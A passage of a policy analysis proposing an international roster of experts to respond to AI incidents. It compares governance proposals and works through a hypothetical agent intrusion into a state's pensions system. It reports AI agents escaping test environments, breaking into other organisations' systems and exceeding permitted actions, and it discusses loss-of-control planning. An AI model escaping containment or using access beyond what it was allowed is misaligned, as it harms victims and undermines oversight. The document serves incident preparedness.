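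Restoring damaged systems doesn't seem to have been a serious gap either. Hugging Face managed with its own staff and a commercial firm, although its security team spent two weeks on the aftermath, according to California's complaint as reported in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. But Hugging Face is an AI company with good engineers and its own powerful computers, and none of these cases shows how a provincial hospital, which has neither, would cope.

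Skilled investigators were available, but they could see only what the developer let them see. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood all worked for or at the invitation of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the damage. Hugging Face's own specialists couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. A network would have to get investigators the records sooner, and on terms that the developer doesn't set alone.

The clearest gap was in explaining technical findings to officials, and Australia is the best example. Its officials had a short email from OpenAI saying it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. They needed someone to tell them within a day how serious the incident was, whether the claim was plausible, and what to demand from the company, such as the agent's full transcript and a list of every other government system it had touched. Australia is a rich country with a capable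 cyber agency, yet the news took nine days to reach the people who coordinate the response. A country with fewer specialists might have taken longer, or never have understood what the email meant.

### Whether anyone needed to travel

The three reviewers from METR and Redwood were the only outside experts who clearly had to work on site, and they worked at the offices of the developer, OpenAI, rather than the victim's. OpenAI kept the unedited transcripts there, and when the reviewers left, they could take only a draft and some supporting material that OpenAI sent them. They had to return twice as OpenAI found more data.

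GOARN sends experts to the affected country because the patients and samples are there. After the Medicare breach, a visiting expert in Canberra could have studied the portal's logs and advised ministers, but the advice could have come by video, and an American company had the fuller record of what the agent did and why. A country that asks for help after an AI incident may therefore gain more from one trusted expert inside the developer's offices than from a team in its capital.

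Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings on 20 July without waiting for anyone to travel. Within a day, they had answered a question that had been open since the attack, sooner than an expert could have arrived by plane.

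## What has been proposed for AI responders, and the objections

Researchers, policy institutes and governments have proposed several plans for handling AI incidents across borders. Most are for sharing information between governments. Only one clearly provides for teams of experts, and it covers them in a few paragraphs. None sets out who would be on a roster, which employers would release them, who would pay, or how soon they would arrive. A fuller design may exist that has attracted little attention.

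### Teams from allied institutes

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, expect little agreement between governments until an AI crisis forces it. Their paper, for the British policy institute Chatham House, recommends preparing for that moment now, partly by creating "allied rapid-response teams of technical experts" to work across borders during a crisis and just after it. The teams would diagnose the threat, help stop it escalating and, ideally, help governments coordinate. The paper cites national computer emergency teams and WHO's use of foreign medical experts in outbreaks as precedents.

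The teams would come first from countries that already trust each other and share intelligence, such as members of the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Chatham House proposes basing them in the international network of AI security institutes, which already test models together. Some of these institutes have agreements with frontier developers that give the institutes access other organisations lack. That access is the proposal's main attraction, because in 2026 outside investigators could see only the records that developers chose to show them.

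But that access depends on politics. Until 11 October 2026, the US government was blocking American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A response network built on such agreements could lose its access during a diplomatic dispute.

Starting with allies would save time, but many of the countries with the fewest AI specialists don't belong to these alliances. A non-aligned government might also refuse a team whose members' governments share intelligence. Chatham House proposes regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for poorer countries, which would partly address these problems. It also suggests that states such as India, Singapore and Switzerland could provide neutral venues for negotiations.

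The paper goes into more detail about documents than about people. It proposes that governments draft agreements in advance, with the main obligations settled and optional parts that they can adapt to the crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. A US-led draft existed years before enough governments were ready to agree. For AI responders, the equivalent would be a standard request form and agreed terms on liability and confidentiality, much like those nuclear responders already have.

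Existing organisations could prepare without waiting for a treaty. The UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Chatham House also wants each government to give itself emergency powers, under judicial limits, to demand data quickly and restrict an AI system temporarily. A visiting team would have no legal authority of its own, so it would have to rely on the host government's powers.

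### Sharing data and warnings

After the Grok scandal, commentators in Just Security proposed a standing "Rapid Response Network" of national AI institutes, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. When an AI harm crossed a border, members would have to exchange data about it within 24 to 48 hours. The network would not send anyone to the affected countries.

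The commentators also want governments to sign agreements that oblige regulators to respond when a counterpart abroad warns them of a serious harm. Each regulator would only have to do what its "domestic capabilities" allow. The commentators suggest a minimum response that every member could manage, which would have to be very modest if the members included countries with no specialists. Under these agreements, such a country would be warned of a danger but would not be sent anyone to deal with it.

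The 48-hour deadline for institutes is attractive, but an institute can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency responsible. If no institute knew during that time, the deadline would have made no difference. The network would also need a deadline for developers to report to their own governments.

The United States and China announced a simpler arrangement in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. Both countries' statements promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither statement mentions lending experts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

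Before the summit, US and Chinese officials had discussed two kinds of warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. One was that a rogue AI system was operating somewhere in the world. The other was that an autonomous system had done something the other country might mistake for an attack. This second kind could be extremely valuable because it might prevent a military response to an accident. It requires a trusted phone line more than a technical team.

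VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. The two countries were still developing it in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the channel seems to rest on the two statements alone.

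Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent getting into websites without permission was a likely reason for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo also thought the channel would need some dedicated technical staff, who could perhaps work from the existing AI institutes.

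On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing such systems, keep a register of significant security incidents, and eventually make that register public. Until governments agree on formal oversight, the scientists want organisations that build or test these systems to adopt strict containment standards themselves. Under these standards, new models would at first run with no connection to outside networks.

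According to CNA's report, the letter covers preventing and recording incidents but doesn't propose a team to respond to them. A register would still help responders check whether another country had seen the same failure, and a network could use the number and type of incidents to decide how many experts it needed. Currently, only the developers have anything close to a full count of incidents.

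### Deciding when an incident needs outside help

A network that treated every AI fault as an emergency would soon exhaust its members. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor would first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. Three kinds of incident would then go straight to international coordination, even if nobody had yet been harmed:

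- A model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's control.
- The developer has lost control of the system.

The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, the assessor would consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders or can be reversed, and whether the incident is one of a series with the same cause. Near misses would also count as incidents.

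The criteria sort each incident into one of three categories. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or provide "capacity support", and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

"Capacity support" might include lending experts, but the paper doesn't develop the idea. A response network probably shouldn't use these criteria to decide whom to help, because a small country may badly need an expert for an incident that threatens no other country. GOARN lends experts to countries in that position.

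The assessors ran this test on paper, already knowing how most of the incidents had turned out. They acknowledge that others might have judged some cases differently. They also rate the harm from Grok's images inconsistently, at level 3 in one passage and at level 4 or 5 in another.

Their most useful finding is that, for most types of incident, the developer is the one that sees the warning signs, and it also has the least reason to report them. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 might well have met the test for loss of control, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But no outside assessor could have applied the test, because none knew about the alert.

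*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for events in which people can regain control of an AI system only by accepting extreme losses, or cannot regain it at all. Such events would be much worse than any published incident of 2025 or 2026. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system is actively resisting control, governments would instead take increasingly drastic steps, each approved at a higher level.

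In the worst cases, several countries might have to shut down systems at the same time, so Gruetzemacher wants them to negotiate the procedure beforehand. The paper deliberately leaves out geopolitics, which is likely to be the hardest part of such a negotiation.

Some of these events could happen faster than people can make decisions. A foreign team would then arrive too late for the first response, but it could be more useful afterwards. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must confirm that the threat is gone before they lift emergency restrictions. Outside experts could check the evidence for them. It is tempting to wind down a response too soon, as WHO did in Guinea in 2014.

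| Proposal | Who would act | Authority | Speed | Lends experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied teams (Chatham House) | AI institutes of allied states | A wider mandate for the institutes' network | No figure | Yes |
| Rapid Response Network (Just Security) | AI institutes, including China's | Binding commitments | Data within 24–48 hours | No |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Parallel public statements | Not announced | No |
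| Scientists' letter of October 2026 | A new international body | For governments to decide | No figure | No |
| Eight criteria (Gomez and colleagues) | Whoever assesses incident reports | None of its own | At once for three kinds of incident | Possibly, as "capacity support" |
| Loss-of-control plan (Gruetzemacher) | Operators and governments | Procedures agreed in advance | Automatic for accidents | Not discussed |

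Nobody has tried any of these schemes in a real incident. A written proposal can show what its authors think is missing and whether its parts fit together, but not whether a company would hand over its records within 48 hours or whether a minister would let a foreigner read them.

Even simpler plans often go untested, which is some reason for pessimism. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports support at the meeting for the view that response capacity "exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans but often haven't tested them, and their staff may never have been trained in them, or may have been trained too long ago to remember. The AI institutes could learn a good deal with little effort by sending each other a mock incident report one night and timing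 the replies.

### National capacity first

A foreign expert can do little for a government that has nobody to receive or act on the advice. West Africa's health ministries had this problem in 2014, when extra experts sometimes added to the confusion. Experts from a roster also leave after a few weeks, while a trained official may stay for years. A government with a limited budget could reasonably prefer to hire two people of its own.

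A group of AI scientists recommended a similar order in 2024. They wanted each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would cooperate, and a new international body would follow in the long term (Fortune, 2024). Triolo told VOA that even the United States and China would need domestic reporting rules before their channel could work. The Australian case also supports the objection, since OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and a roster of foreign experts would not have fixed that.

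But not every country can build this capacity. A state with a few hundred thousand people may never employ a specialist in how AI agents fail, and if it did, a company could easily hire that person away. Even large countries will probably lack experience with the rarest incidents. GOARN lends experts in dangerous diseases for much the same reason.

The objection is right about what should come first, but the wait need not be long. A government needs a contact point reachable at all hours and an official with the authority to accept help, and it could arrange both within months. If governments had to build a full AI institute before asking for assistance, the countries that most need a roster would be the last to use it.

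### Engineering failures for companies to fix

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. If so, the remedy is better engineering, such as testing hacking agents in environments they can't escape, and an international team that arrives after an escape is a poor substitute.

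The signatories partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and said stronger test environments could have prevented them. Fortune (2026) also reported that the main victim, Hugging Face, contained the July intrusion on its own.

LeCun is probably right that most of the published incidents were engineering failures. But the case for a roster doesn't depend on existential risk, and engineering failures still need investigators, just as governments investigate plane crashes caused by a badly fitted part. The victims here were other organisations, which couldn't repair OpenAI's test environment or tell whose agents had attacked them.

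The companies have also been slow to fix these failures. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July 2026, and another of its agents escaped in September, after the company had promised improvements. Fortune reported that even people inside the AI laboratories wanted the government to step in after the Hugging Face attack.

The objection is stronger against a large network than a small one. If better containment prevents most accidents, a permanent corps of AI responders would have little to do. A list of 30 people with other jobs would cost much less, and those people would also respond to deliberate attacks, which a developer's engineers can't prevent by containing their own tests.

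### Existing law

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters in October, a few days before the scientists published their letter, that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. One advantage of relying on the Act is that it is already law, while a new international body could take years to negotiate and might still have no power over companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names loss of control as one of four high-risk areas, and developers who sign it commit to reporting incidents.

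The Act can also place legal duties on a company, which no roster can do. A regulator may be able to demand records that visiting experts can only request.

However, the reporting rules may miss the incidents that matter here. Gomez and colleagues found that the Act counts an incident as serious only if harm has occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. If an agent broke into a government server, read some internal files and left without doing visible damage, the developer might not have to report the break-in, even though it had lost control of the agent.

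The reports are also useful only if someone can understand them. The Future Society's account of the London meeting describes a mismatch between the AI institutes, which have the technical skill but can't compel companies to act, and the regulators, which have legal powers but too few people who can use them well. It recommends formal links between the two and outside technical advisers for regulators. A roster could supply some of those advisers.

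Virkkunen's argument is also much less useful outside Europe. A government in Africa or the Pacific can't enforce the AI Act against an American developer. It could pass its own law, but a developer with no office or staff in the country might ignore it.

### Rival states and each other's experts

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, and each regards it as a source of national power. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and the United States has little reason to restrict its own industry through international agreements. A visiting expert who learned how a rival's best model had failed could take home commercial and military secrets. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not share its AI advances with China, because "we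 are leading by a lot" (translated from VietNamNet's report).

VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. If a phone line is near the limit of what the two countries will accept, they would clearly not accept an American team inside a Chinese laboratory.

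This seems correct, and a network that depended on such visits would fail. But most requests for help wouldn't require them. A government in Southeast Asia could invite experts from Japan and Switzerland to examine its own damaged systems, and neither superpower would have to let foreign experts in.

Investigators can also learn a lot without a model's weights. The reviewers from METR and Redwood worked mainly from transcripts, which a developer could edit to remove sensitive details before sharing them. The developer could also remove embarrassing evidence, though. A neutral expert whom both governments accept might compare the edited version with the original, but that expert would again need access to the sensitive details.

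Remote cooperation may be easier to accept. China joined WHO's SARS research groups five days before it let foreign investigators into Guangdong. Some Chinese institutions also support international arrangements for AI emergencies, at least in principle. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, notes that the world has no agile and coordinated way to respond to AI risks. It points to nuclear safety and the International Health Regulations as models, and cites the nuclear Assistance Convention. The report favours a UN-centred system, whereas Chatham House would begin with allies.

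The objection is hardest to answer when the evidence is inside a rival state. If a Chinese model running on servers in China damaged an American power company, American investigators could study the company's computers, but they would need the Chinese government's agreement to see the model's records. The incident channel might at least give them someone to ask for those records.

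## A request for AI assistance worked through step by step

Suppose a company in state B runs an AI agent that gets into state A's pensions system, and state A asks for help from an expert roster modelled on GOARN. No such roster exists, so everything in this table is an assumption.

| Detail | Assumption |
|---|---|
| State A | 5 million people, a national cyber team of 12, no specialists in AI agents |
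| System affected | Pays 900,000 pensioners |
| Agent enters the system | Day −20 |
| Company notices and stops the agent | Day −14 |
| Company emails A's cyber team | Day 0 |
| What A finds | New bank details for 300 pensioners and an administrator account nobody recognises |
| A asks for help | Day 1 |
| Next pension payment | Day 9 |
| Team requested | Five people for 14 days |

The company also developed the model, and the agent was working through a training exercise. A's pensions minister has until day 8 to decide whether to pay everyone on time. If she pays, some money may go to the wrong accounts, and if she waits, 900,000 people go without their income.

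### The first hours

GOARN's first step is easy to adapt to AI incidents. A's national cyber team sends a request to a single duty office, and A stays in charge of the response. A health ministry can consult WHO's country office about what help to request, but A's cyber team has no equivalent. A standard form would partly make up for this. On it, A would give the skills, dates and languages that GOARN asks for, and would also state which company ran the agent, whether that company has agreed to share its records, and which countries' experts A would refuse.

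A shouldn't have to establish what kind of incident this is before it gets help. In October 2026, the US standards, electronic intelligence and civilian cyber defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. Under these practices, the intrusion wouldn't be a control incident if a hidden command on a web page had sent the agent into the pensions system. A's own logs might look the same either way.

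Experts on a roster will often be too slow to stop an agent. In this case, the company had stopped it two weeks before A knew about it. In other cases, the agent might finish its work within minutes. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 warned that attacks and agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. Only automatic controls on the company's side can respond that quickly.

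The best remedy on A's side is probably a phone call from an expert on duty to A's cyber team within, say, two hours. The expert could tell the team to copy its logs to a separate machine, disable the unknown account without deleting it, and ask the company in writing to keep all its records. A's staff can do all of this themselves.

Such a service would be expensive. Covering every hour of the year takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts, while ten missions a year like this one would take only 700 person-days. The network could save money by sharing the shifts among members in different time zones and paying people a small retainer to be on call, but staff would still spend more time waiting for requests than working on missions.

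Late warnings may do more harm than slow experts. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 84 days, so logs kept for 90 days would have had six days left. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Mitiga sells help with such investigations, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. A could keep the logs of its most important systems for a year, though it would have to pay for the storage and protect more sensitive records.

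If B were the United States, the American government might learn of the incident well before A did. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the White House announced that developers must report such events (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement didn't explain how officials would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report. A Pentagon official is designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The reports will go to federal officials, so a foreign victim would still depend on the company or the American government to tell it.

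### Choosing five people

A sensible team might include a leader who has run a government's response to a cyberattack, a specialist in database forensics, two people who can interpret the records of AI agents, and someone with experience advising ministers. National cyber agencies and security firms employ plenty of people who could fill the first two posts. The two agent specialists would be much harder to find, because most people with that skill work for frontier developers, AI security institutes or a few research organisations.

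GOARN's unpaid staff loans should work for institutes and universities, particularly since an employer can spare someone for 14 days more easily than for four to eight weeks. Security firms and small research groups would probably need a fee, as in the EU's cyber reserve. Starting a new search for each mission, as GOARN does, would take too long, because A's minister must decide in eight days and a search could use up half of them. Employers should instead agree once a year to release named people at, say, 48 hours' notice. Some would still back out when called, so the roster should list more people than there are posts.

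Some of the best-qualified people work for the company under investigation. The US government has already relied on a developer to help after its own incidents. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI, said the government immediately told Anthropic to assist the organisations affected by its incidents and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Making a company repair damage at its own expense is fair, but relying on its help is a bad way to learn whether it was careless.

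A's team should therefore include nobody from the company, but the company should name engineers who will answer the team's questions within a day. Employees of rival developers are only slightly better candidates, because their employers would gain from a damning report and a look at a competitor's methods. Everyone on the team should declare shares, recent jobs, and payments or free services from any developer. These rules slow the team down. Outsiders might spend three of their 14 days learning how the company organises its records, which an employee would already know.

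The team will also need AI models to help it read the records, which may run to millions of words. The US agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. METR and Redwood couldn't fully meet that standard at OpenAI. But using another developer's model could mean sending one company's confidential records to a competitor. The team could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, though the model might be less capable.

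### What the team may see

In an epidemic, the requesting state can usually give experts most of the evidence they need, but A can do that for only some of its questions.

| Question | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which pension records changed? | Database logs and an old backup | A |
| Did the agent create the unknown account? | Logs from both sides, compared | A and the company |
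| Why did the agent enter the system? | Transcripts of its reasoning and actions | The company |
| Did other agents enter other systems in A? | The company's network logs | The company |
| Would the agent do it again? | A repeat of the exercise with the same model | The company |

The minister's urgent question is the one A can answer without the company. The database specialist can compare the current bank details with a backup from day −21, ask the pensions agency which changes were genuine, and identify the 300 suspicious ones. The backup should be one stored offline, because whoever controlled the administrator account might have altered the logs. An ordinary forensic specialist could do this work, and once it is done A can pay the other 899,700 pensioners on time.

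Answering the other questions requires the company's records. The October practices would help if the company had followed them. According to National Law Review's summary, a company should keep, as far as an investigation requires, the model's weights and earlier versions, the environment in which the agent ran, network logs, and records of actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected. The company should also keep time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's reasoning and use of tools. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, which fits this case. A business that only rents an agent might have kept far less.

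The agencies also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the responders of affected organisations. This is the most useful item in the document for a response network, because A could name the visiting team as its responders. But the practices are voluntary, and lawyers may advise the company to be careful. A National Law Review article written by lawyers suggests that companies have a lawyer direct some investigations so that they can keep the findings out of court. A company that does this will hesitate to give those findings to a foreign government.

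An access agreement signed before any incident is the best available remedy. The company would promise to freeze its records within a day of a request and to admit two named reviewers to its offices within three days (both periods are assumptions). It would also have to let the reviewers run their own searches, because OpenAI's first selection of material for METR and Redwood was badly incomplete.

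Signing would take up the company's staff time and expose it to lawsuits, so it would need a reason to sign. Governments could make signing a condition of buying its products. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted similar contract terms, giving customers audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments on evidence. But an ordinary contract protects a customer against failures in the service it bought, and the agent in this case wasn't working for A. The contract would have to cover harm by any of the company's agents, and A, as a small customer, would have to demand this together with other governments. They might then pay higher prices or lose a supplier.

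*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority write a set of scenarios and that developers, cloud companies and governments file plans for them in advance, covering what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and those that broke their promises could forfeit a bond. One scenario could be an agent inside a foreign government's system. A would then know before day 0 whom to call and what to expect.

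Mengesha also explains why companies are unlikely to volunteer. Good preparation benefits society as a whole, while each company bears its own costs and loses the freedom to decide later. The registry would need an authority strong enough to check the plans, and that authority may be as hard to create as the roster.

If the company refused to cooperate, A would have to ask B's government to compel it. An independent investigator in B would be a useful partner, but A would still depend on B's voluntary help. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create one such investigator in the US, a five-member board that would examine major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks without acting as a regulator.

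### Secrets on both sides

B's government might object even if the company were willing to help. Britain had this problem in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

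Anthropic had already launched one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. But the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The administration soon reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. When he was asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

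The block applied to testing new models, not to the records of past incidents, and it seems to have lasted only a few weeks. But a 14-day mission could easily fall within that period, and Britain is a close ally with the world's best-funded institute of this kind. Earlier in 2026 the US government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If B had a similar rule, most of A's team couldn't repeat the training exercise with the model, whatever the company's own agreement allowed.

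A's best option would be to divide the team. Two people whom B's government accepts, perhaps B's own nationals from a university, would read the transcripts in the company's offices and take no copies. The other three would work in A, where the pension records would stay. The two groups would exchange only a list of times, accounts and actions. If somebody had to run the model again, B's AI institute could do it while the pair watched.

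Dividing the team has a serious drawback. Nobody sees all the evidence, and gaps in the company's records would be harder to notice. A would also have to trust two people whom B had approved. That may be acceptable when B is friendly and the company merely made a mistake. If A suspects that B's government was involved, the arrangement won't work, and A will have to rely on its own logs.

Some of A's secrets are already in B. If the agent read pensioners' files, the company's transcripts probably contain their names and bank details. A needs the company to keep the transcripts as evidence but would like it to delete the personal data. Participants in NIST's workshop recognised this conflict between preserving records and protecting their contents. NIST plans further guidance on logs and evidence but has set no deadlines. In the meantime, the company could seal one complete copy and let the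 reviewers work from another with the bank details removed.

A might also worry about where the company sends its incident report. The October practices ask companies to share information voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and with the NSA, an intelligence agency. A wouldn't want the NSA to learn of a security hole in its pensions system before A had closed it. The agencies want these reports to concentrate on what the agent did and why, so the company could probably leave out the details of A's weaknesses, and A should ask for that in its first reply.

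### Reports and departure

The three experts in A can work much as GOARN's do, with the team leader reporting to A's incident manager. The two in B are in a harder position because they work for A while the company controls the building, the computers and probably the terms of a confidentiality agreement. They need to have the team leader as their only supervisor, and they need written permission to tell A's government anything that affects the safety of its systems.

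GOARN lets the incident manager clear an expert's report. In this case, both A and the company would want to remove material. The access agreement could let A withhold details of its defences and the company withhold trade secrets, but neither should be able to delete a finding because it is embarrassing. The report should mark every removal. If the company and the team disagree, the report can include the company's reply.

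Deciding when the team should leave is also difficult. An AI agent has no incubation period, so a fixed wait like Ebola's 42 days would be arbitrary. The October practices suggest better tests, although the agencies wrote them for companies restarting their own agents. A could fully reconnect the system after rebuilding it from a clean copy, checking that the alarms work, and repeating the agent's steps to see whether the new defences catch them. Someone senior should then sign a statement of the remaining risks.

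The company's side needs a test as well. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Good behavior in five repeats of the exercise would therefore be only modest evidence that the company has fixed the agent. The experts could leave on schedule and hold a video call a month later to review any new activity, which would take perhaps half a day of each person's time.

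### How many people the roster needs

Ten missions a year like this one would use 700 person-days, or an average of about two people in the field at a time, compared with GOARN's average of 13. At €1,500 a day, which is a guess at what the EU's reserve might pay, the experts' time would cost about €1 million a year, excluding travel and the duty office.

Ten missions a year may be too many at first. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outsider. At that rate, about 45 cases a year would reach an outsider, and more than one in five of them would have to lead to a request to make ten missions. None of the 30 is known to have led to one, but governments can't request help from a roster that doesn't exist.

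The average also does not show the busy periods, which determine how many names the list needs. The survey of GOARN's partners suggested that between 22% and 40% could send someone immediately. Applying these shares to individual AI experts gives a range, though only as a rough guess.

| Situation | People needed at once | Roster if 40% are free | Roster if 22% are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mission | 5 | 13 | 23 |
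| Three missions at once | 15 | 38 | 69 |
| One faulty model, ten countries | 50 | 125 | 228 |

If ten incidents a year happened at random times, the network would have no mission under way about two-thirds of the time, and three or more at once on only two or three days a year. A roster of 40 to 70 people would therefore be enough for an ordinary year.

A fault in a widely used model could exhaust a list of that size. But the ten countries would all need records from the same company, so they could share one group of investigators there. If each country had three experts and a shared group of four worked at the company, the total would fall from 50 experts to 34. The countries would have to agree beforehand that the group would report to all of them equally.

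In most years, access looks like a tighter limit than the number of experts. If the roster had 400 names instead of 40, A would still need only five people, and the pair in B would still be waiting for the company to open its records. The British institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it had more money than any comparable body. The number of experts would matter more for agent specialists, who fill two of the five places. Ten teams working at once would need 20 of them, and the network might not find 20 after excluding everyone who works for the developer involved.

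This suggests spending money on access agreements before recruiting many people. A network with 15 experts and agreements with the five largest developers would probably help A more than one with 100 experts and no agreements.

### Which kinds of help would work

A roster helps least with **stopping the agent**. Only the company could switch the agent off, and it had done so before A knew anything. A could still cut off any remaining access on its own side. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, so A's staff would need to cancel passwords and permissions across all of them. An expert could explain this by telephone.

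**Restoring the pensions system** is a job for A's own engineers and a commercial firm, which will be faster than the roster and can stay for months. The roster would contribute one or two days of advice on when to reconnect. If a country couldn't afford a firm, that advice would leave its main need unmet, and the country would do better to ask an ally or a development bank to pay for one.

**Investigating** could produce the most valuable results, but it depends on the company's cooperation. With an access agreement, the team might establish within 14 days why the agent entered the system and whether other agents had visited other ministries. Without one, it could tell A little beyond what happened inside A's own network. That would still be useful, but a good forensic firm could find out most of it. The network should explain this limit when governments ask for help, or they will expect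 a full explanation that the team can't deliver without access.

**Explaining the findings to officials** could start on day 1 with two people on a video call. They would need only A's logs, the company's email and a few hours of the minister's time before day 8. They could tell her that "no evidence of harm" may mean that nobody has looked, and list what A should demand from the company. A frank answer would help her. Even a refusal would be useful, because she would then know that A had to check its other systems without waiting for the company.
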